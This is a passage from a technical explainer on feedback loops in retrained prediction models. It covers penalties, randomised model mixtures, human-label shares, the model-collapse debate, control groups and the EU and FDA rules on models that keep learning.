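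An operator can weaken a loop by penalising large predictions. Suppose that after the service deploys predictions f(t), the average outcome is a·f\* + g·f(t). Here f\* is the part of the outcome that the model does not influence, such as the quality of the clips, and a is its strength. The product a·f\* is what the earlier formula called s. At each retraining, the service chooses f to minimise the average of

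(f − Y)² + δ·f²,

where Y is the recorded outcome and δ is the size of the penalty. At the minimum for a given clip, the slope is zero, so 2(f − average of Y) + 2δf = 0. Solving for f gives Hardt's update rule:

f(t+1) = (a·f\* + g·f(t))/(1 + δ).

The penalty divides the loop gain by 1 + δ. Retraining therefore converges from every starting point if and only if |g| is below 1 + δ, and it settles at a·f\*/(1 + δ − g). With a = 1 and g = 1.5, predictions that start at zero develop as follows, in multiples of f\*:

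| Penalty δ | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | 13.19 | −2 (unstable) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Without the penalty, the fixed point is −2f\*. A model there would be performatively stable but would rank the clips in reverse order of quality. With δ = 1, retraining settles at 2f\*, which gives the clips the same ranking and relative gaps as f\* but is not the stable point of the original loop.

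Predictions at a penalised fixed point are too low. The average outcome is 1 + δ times the prediction, so with δ = 1 the service predicts 2f\* and records an average of 4f\*. A service that only ranks clips can accept this error, but a bank that sets interest rates from predicted default rates cannot.

If only the ranking matters, the service can instead rescale all its predictions to the same overall size after each retraining. The predictions for all clips form one arrow, with a coordinate for each clip. Hardt proved that the tangent of half the angle between this arrow and f\* shrinks each round to at most g/(a + g) of its previous value, unless the arrow starts directly opposite f\*. With a = 1 and g = 1.5, that factor is 0.6, so an arrow that starts at a right angle to f\* is within nine degrees of it after five rounds. Rescaling works however strong the feedback is, provided it is positive.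 At g = −1.5, predictions that match f\* would reverse their ranking every round.

Hardt's basic result assumes that:

- the average outcome is linear in the prediction (for yes-or-no outcomes, the log-odds can be linear instead);
- the gain is the same for every item;
- f\* and the gain stay the same from round to round;
- the model is flexible enough to match the average outcome for every item, and there is enough data to do so;
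- every kind of item keeps appearing in the data.

The last assumption rules out lock-in, because a penalty cannot correct the prediction for a clip that the service never shows.

If the gain differs between items, the direction is no longer exact, but a penalty can still help. Ordinary retraining ranked the earlier clips A and B, which have appeals of 30 and 20 seconds and gains of 0.5 and 0.75, in the wrong order. Any penalty δ above 0.25 corrects the order, and with δ = 1 the predictions settle at 20 and 16 seconds. But recorded watch time falls from 60 to 40 seconds for A and from 80 to 32 for B, because the service promotes both clips less. A company that earns money from watch time may not accept that loss.

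### Penalising change instead of size

A penalty λ on the distance from the last model makes each retraining take a smaller step. With squared error, the model moves 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the new best fit. The penalty doesn't change the fixed point and, like other ways of taking smaller steps, cannot settle a loop with a gain above 1.

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) uses this penalty to counter the permanent fluctuations that sampling noise causes. In the paper's linear example, the fluctuations die out if λ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, or if the number of cases per round slowly increases. The growing penalty makes the steps smaller each round, so the model would also become slower to respond when the audience changes.

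Kabra and Patel also show that a penalty on size can sometimes move retraining from a stable model to the optimal one. Suppose a forecast θ leads to outcomes with an average of 1 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 0.2 + 0.5θ, so higher forecasts make the outcomes more variable. Retraining without a penalty settles at θ = 2, where the average squared error is 1.44. The optimal forecast is 0.8, with an error of 0.72, and a penalty of 0.75 makes retraining settle there. They acknowledge that finding the right penalty requires good estimates of how outcomes respond to the forecast. An operator with such estimates could often calculate the best model directly.

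### Choosing at random among models

Some loops have no stable model. In the alternating example, a forecast of ½ or more makes the outcome 0, and a lower forecast makes it 1. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the operator pick a model at random for each prediction. They call such a mixture of models performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

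They proved that any no-regret algorithm produces such a mixture, however the data respond. The no-regret guarantee covers the average loss over T rounds, even if each round's data react to the model just deployed. Picking one of the T deployed models at random gives the same average loss, so the mixture is stable to within the total regret divided by T, apart from sampling errors that cancel out on average.

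One no-regret method for squared error is to retrain on all past data, not just the latest round. In the alternating example, each forecast is then the average of all the outcomes so far. A run that starts at 0 goes

0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, …

and approaches ½. The squared error, which was 1 in every round of the old cycle, falls towards 0.25. A forecast of ½ alone always produces the outcome 0, but an equal mixture of ½ and 0.49 produces 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The best fixed forecast for those data is ½. The mixture's average error is 0.255, compared with 0.25 for that forecast, so an operator would gain almost nothing by switching.

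For this example, the general bound on the distance from stability after T deployments is (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 deployments and 0.008 after 1,000. For losses without curvature, the bound shrinks only with the square root of T, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many deployments. That many deployments could take a long time. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

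Their later method needs roughly d·log(1/ε) deployments, ignoring smaller factors, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted distance from stability. Each deployment shows which direction would reduce the loss, and the method uses this to rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. It then calculates, without further deployments, how much weight to give each deployed model.

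In the alternating example, the method is a binary search. Deploying a forecast of ½ produces 0, so the next forecast should be lower. Deploying ¼ produces 1, so the next should be higher, and the following forecasts are ⅜ and 7/16. After ten deployments, the last forecast is within 0.001 of ½, and an equal mixture of that forecast and ½ is stable to within 0.0005. The earlier bound guarantees that precision only after about 22,000 deployments.

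Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high precision is required. A credit model with ten parameters might need dozens of deployments, but the method is no use for a neural network with billions of parameters. The loss must also be convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture stays at least 0.25 away from stability.

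The operator can replace the mixture that this method returns with a single model, using the average of the mixture's parameters, if the ratio εβ/γ from the convergence theorem is at most 1, where ε is again the sensitivity. The single model is just as close to stability as the mixture. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, a case the convergence theorem does not cover.

A stable mixture, like a stable model, can still be bad. The definition compares the mixture with other models only on the data the mixture produced, and another model might have produced better data. In the alternating example, the mixture happens to be nearly optimal.

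The method also treats similar people differently. Two students with the same record may fall on opposite sides of a cutoff because the school drew different models for them. The guarantee assumes that each person responds to the prediction they received. If borrowers learned which models a bank was mixing and adjusted their applications to the whole mixture, they would violate that assumption.

With several firms, the mixture is made up of whole rounds, each containing the models that all the firms deployed together. To reproduce it, the firms would all need to draw the same round. The guarantee would not apply if each firm drew independently from its own past models.

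### Fresh labels from people

Data from outside the loop can limit how far errors build up inside it. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that tags photos and later learns from the tags on the internet. In each round, people add m new labels of their own and the model adds k. The developer then retrains the model on everything so far. If the model's outputs are never more biased than its training data by more than b, the total bias stays below

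b·(m + k)/m.

This is b divided by the share of new labels that come from people. If half come from people, the bias can at most double, to 2b, and if a tenth do, it can reach 10b. The formula is the fixed point of the one-number loop, s/(1 − g), with s = b and g = k/(m + k), where the gain g is the model's share of the new labels.

A model can keep b small by imitating the variety in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, one-third are doctors, and the photos give no clue which is which. A classifier that always picks the likelier label labels every woman a nurse. If half the labels in the next dataset are old and half come from this classifier, the nurses' share rises to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses keeps the share at 67%, but its labels are right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first classifier.

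Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three settings. An image classifier stayed stable, in line with the bound. In a model that identified what people in photos were doing, gender bias grew quickly, which was within the bound because b was already large at the start. Language models became more toxic and repetitive over time, but much less so when they sampled words at random than when they searched for the most probable text. Overfitting the language model to its training data also made the search method much more stable.

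The bound requires human labels that the model has not influenced, unlike the house sales in Khritankov's simulation. It also assumes that the model does not change which photos people upload.

Hardt derives a similar result for language models. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest is human text, each round of retraining multiplies the model's deviation from human text by λ. With 90% synthetic text, the deviation halves about every seven rounds. The deviation still approaches zero if the human share shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the human shares over all rounds grows without limit.

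Keeping all the old synthetic text makes this much slower. If a tenth of each new batch is human text and the developer never deletes anything, the deviation after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1). Halving it then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the model has already been through. But Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which a large pool of old data reduces. Choosing how much old data to keep therefore involves the same tradeoff as choosing between short and long evaluation windows.

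### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that are trained on the output of earlier models. In a simple version, someone fits a bell curve to real data, draws the same number of new points from the curve, fits another curve to those points and repeats. Sampling errors accumulate because no new real data correct them. The curve's variance shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance between its centre and the true centre grows without limit.

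*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have overstated the threat. It finds eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, some of which conflict. In one experiment, for example, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while others saw the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error had stopped rising.

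Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many prominent experiments delete all earlier data each round and train only on the latest model's output, which leading AI companies do not do. They do consider the loss of rare kinds of data a real danger. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) agrees that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone and that accumulating real data can mitigate it.

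Even a small share of synthetic data can keep a model's error from falling below a certain level. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, a result known as strong model collapse. The result does not show that the error grows with each round. In terms of the loop, the synthetic data move the fixed point without necessarily making it unstable. The effect can also depend on the training procedure. In a linear model, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds strong collapse when training mixes real and synthetic data, but not when it uses them in two stages.

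Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe the minimum share of human data needed as an open question. They derive a new bound because an earlier one can become meaningless for models with very many possible outputs. A developer who collects text from the web may not know what share of it is human. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text, notes that existing remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data or has reliable labels.

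### Control groups, gradual release and simulation

A platform can produce its own outside data by keeping some users out of the loop. Suppose the video service shows clips in random order to 5% of visitors. Predictions don't affect what these visitors see, so their watch time reflects each clip's own appeal. If the service gives their records a weight of c in retraining, the loop gain falls from g to (1 − c)g. For the clip with a gain of 1.2, the loop settles if the weight is above one-sixth. With a weight of one-half, the gain is 0.6 and the prediction settles at 82.5 seconds.

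To give 5% of visitors half the total weight, the service must count each of their records 19 times as heavily as a record from anyone else, which makes the predictions noisier. Those visitors also get worse recommendations. A hospital has a much more serious problem, because it cannot ethically ignore warnings about some patients just to get clean data.

A different kind of control group stays on an old version of the model for months. Most A/B tests compare each release with the one before, so many small changes can pass and add up to a large one. The ceiling on win rates at Meta has the same limitation. Comparing current users with a group that still has the first version would show the total change. Neither kind of control group is fully isolated if its members share roads, prices or creators with everyone else.

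Gradual release limits the harm from a bad update, but an early stage can make a loop look safer than it is. For example, a navigation app's forecasts might have a gain of −1.5 if every driver used them. In a trial with 10% of drivers, the forecasts change traffic only a tenth as much, so the gain is −0.15 and they settle almost immediately. The loop becomes unstable once the app reaches two-thirds of drivers, where the gain is −1. An operator who measures the gain at 5%, 10% and 20% of drivers could see that it grows in magnitude with the number of users and estimate when it will reach that point. The problem is smaller when the feedback stays within each user's own account, because even a small trial then contains the whole loop.

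Simulation lets an operator look for problems before they affect anyone. The operator must guess how people will respond, so simulation is better for finding a safe range of settings than for predicting one outcome. For example, if the gain could be anywhere from −1.2 to 0.5 and the readings could be up to two rounds old, the delay formula given earlier shows that a step size below 0.28 is safe throughout that range. Simulating unexpected responses can also show where the operator needs a backstop, such as a limit on trading or a reset to an earlier model. These backstops cap the damage from a deviation even when the gain stays above 1.

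### Legal duties

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. According to one recital, this helps them deal with risks from systems that keep learning.

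These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, but an amendment has moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's legal briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028, as Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* reports. The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

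Article 15 is about biased outputs, so it does not obviously cover an autobidder that oscillates without treating anyone unfairly, and Annex III does not list ordinary ad bidding or video recommendation. The article also sets no limit on a loop's gain and requires no stability test, so a provider would have to decide how to show that it had reduced the risk as far as possible. Measurements with added noise or a control group would be reasonable evidence.

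In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get future changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), suggests that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

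The plan must list specific, limited changes that the maker can verify. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it should also state how often the changes may happen, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply to all devices or only some. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new application. The guidance is not legally binding, but such a plan limits the step size and frequency of updates and requires each update to pass a test before it reaches patients.

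That test may be unreliable if earlier warnings have altered the patient records it uses, as in the simulations by Vaid and colleagues. A device maker could then reject a version that identifies patients in danger and accept one that has learned to treat them as safe. The maker would need to judge new versions partly on patients whose care the old version did not affect.
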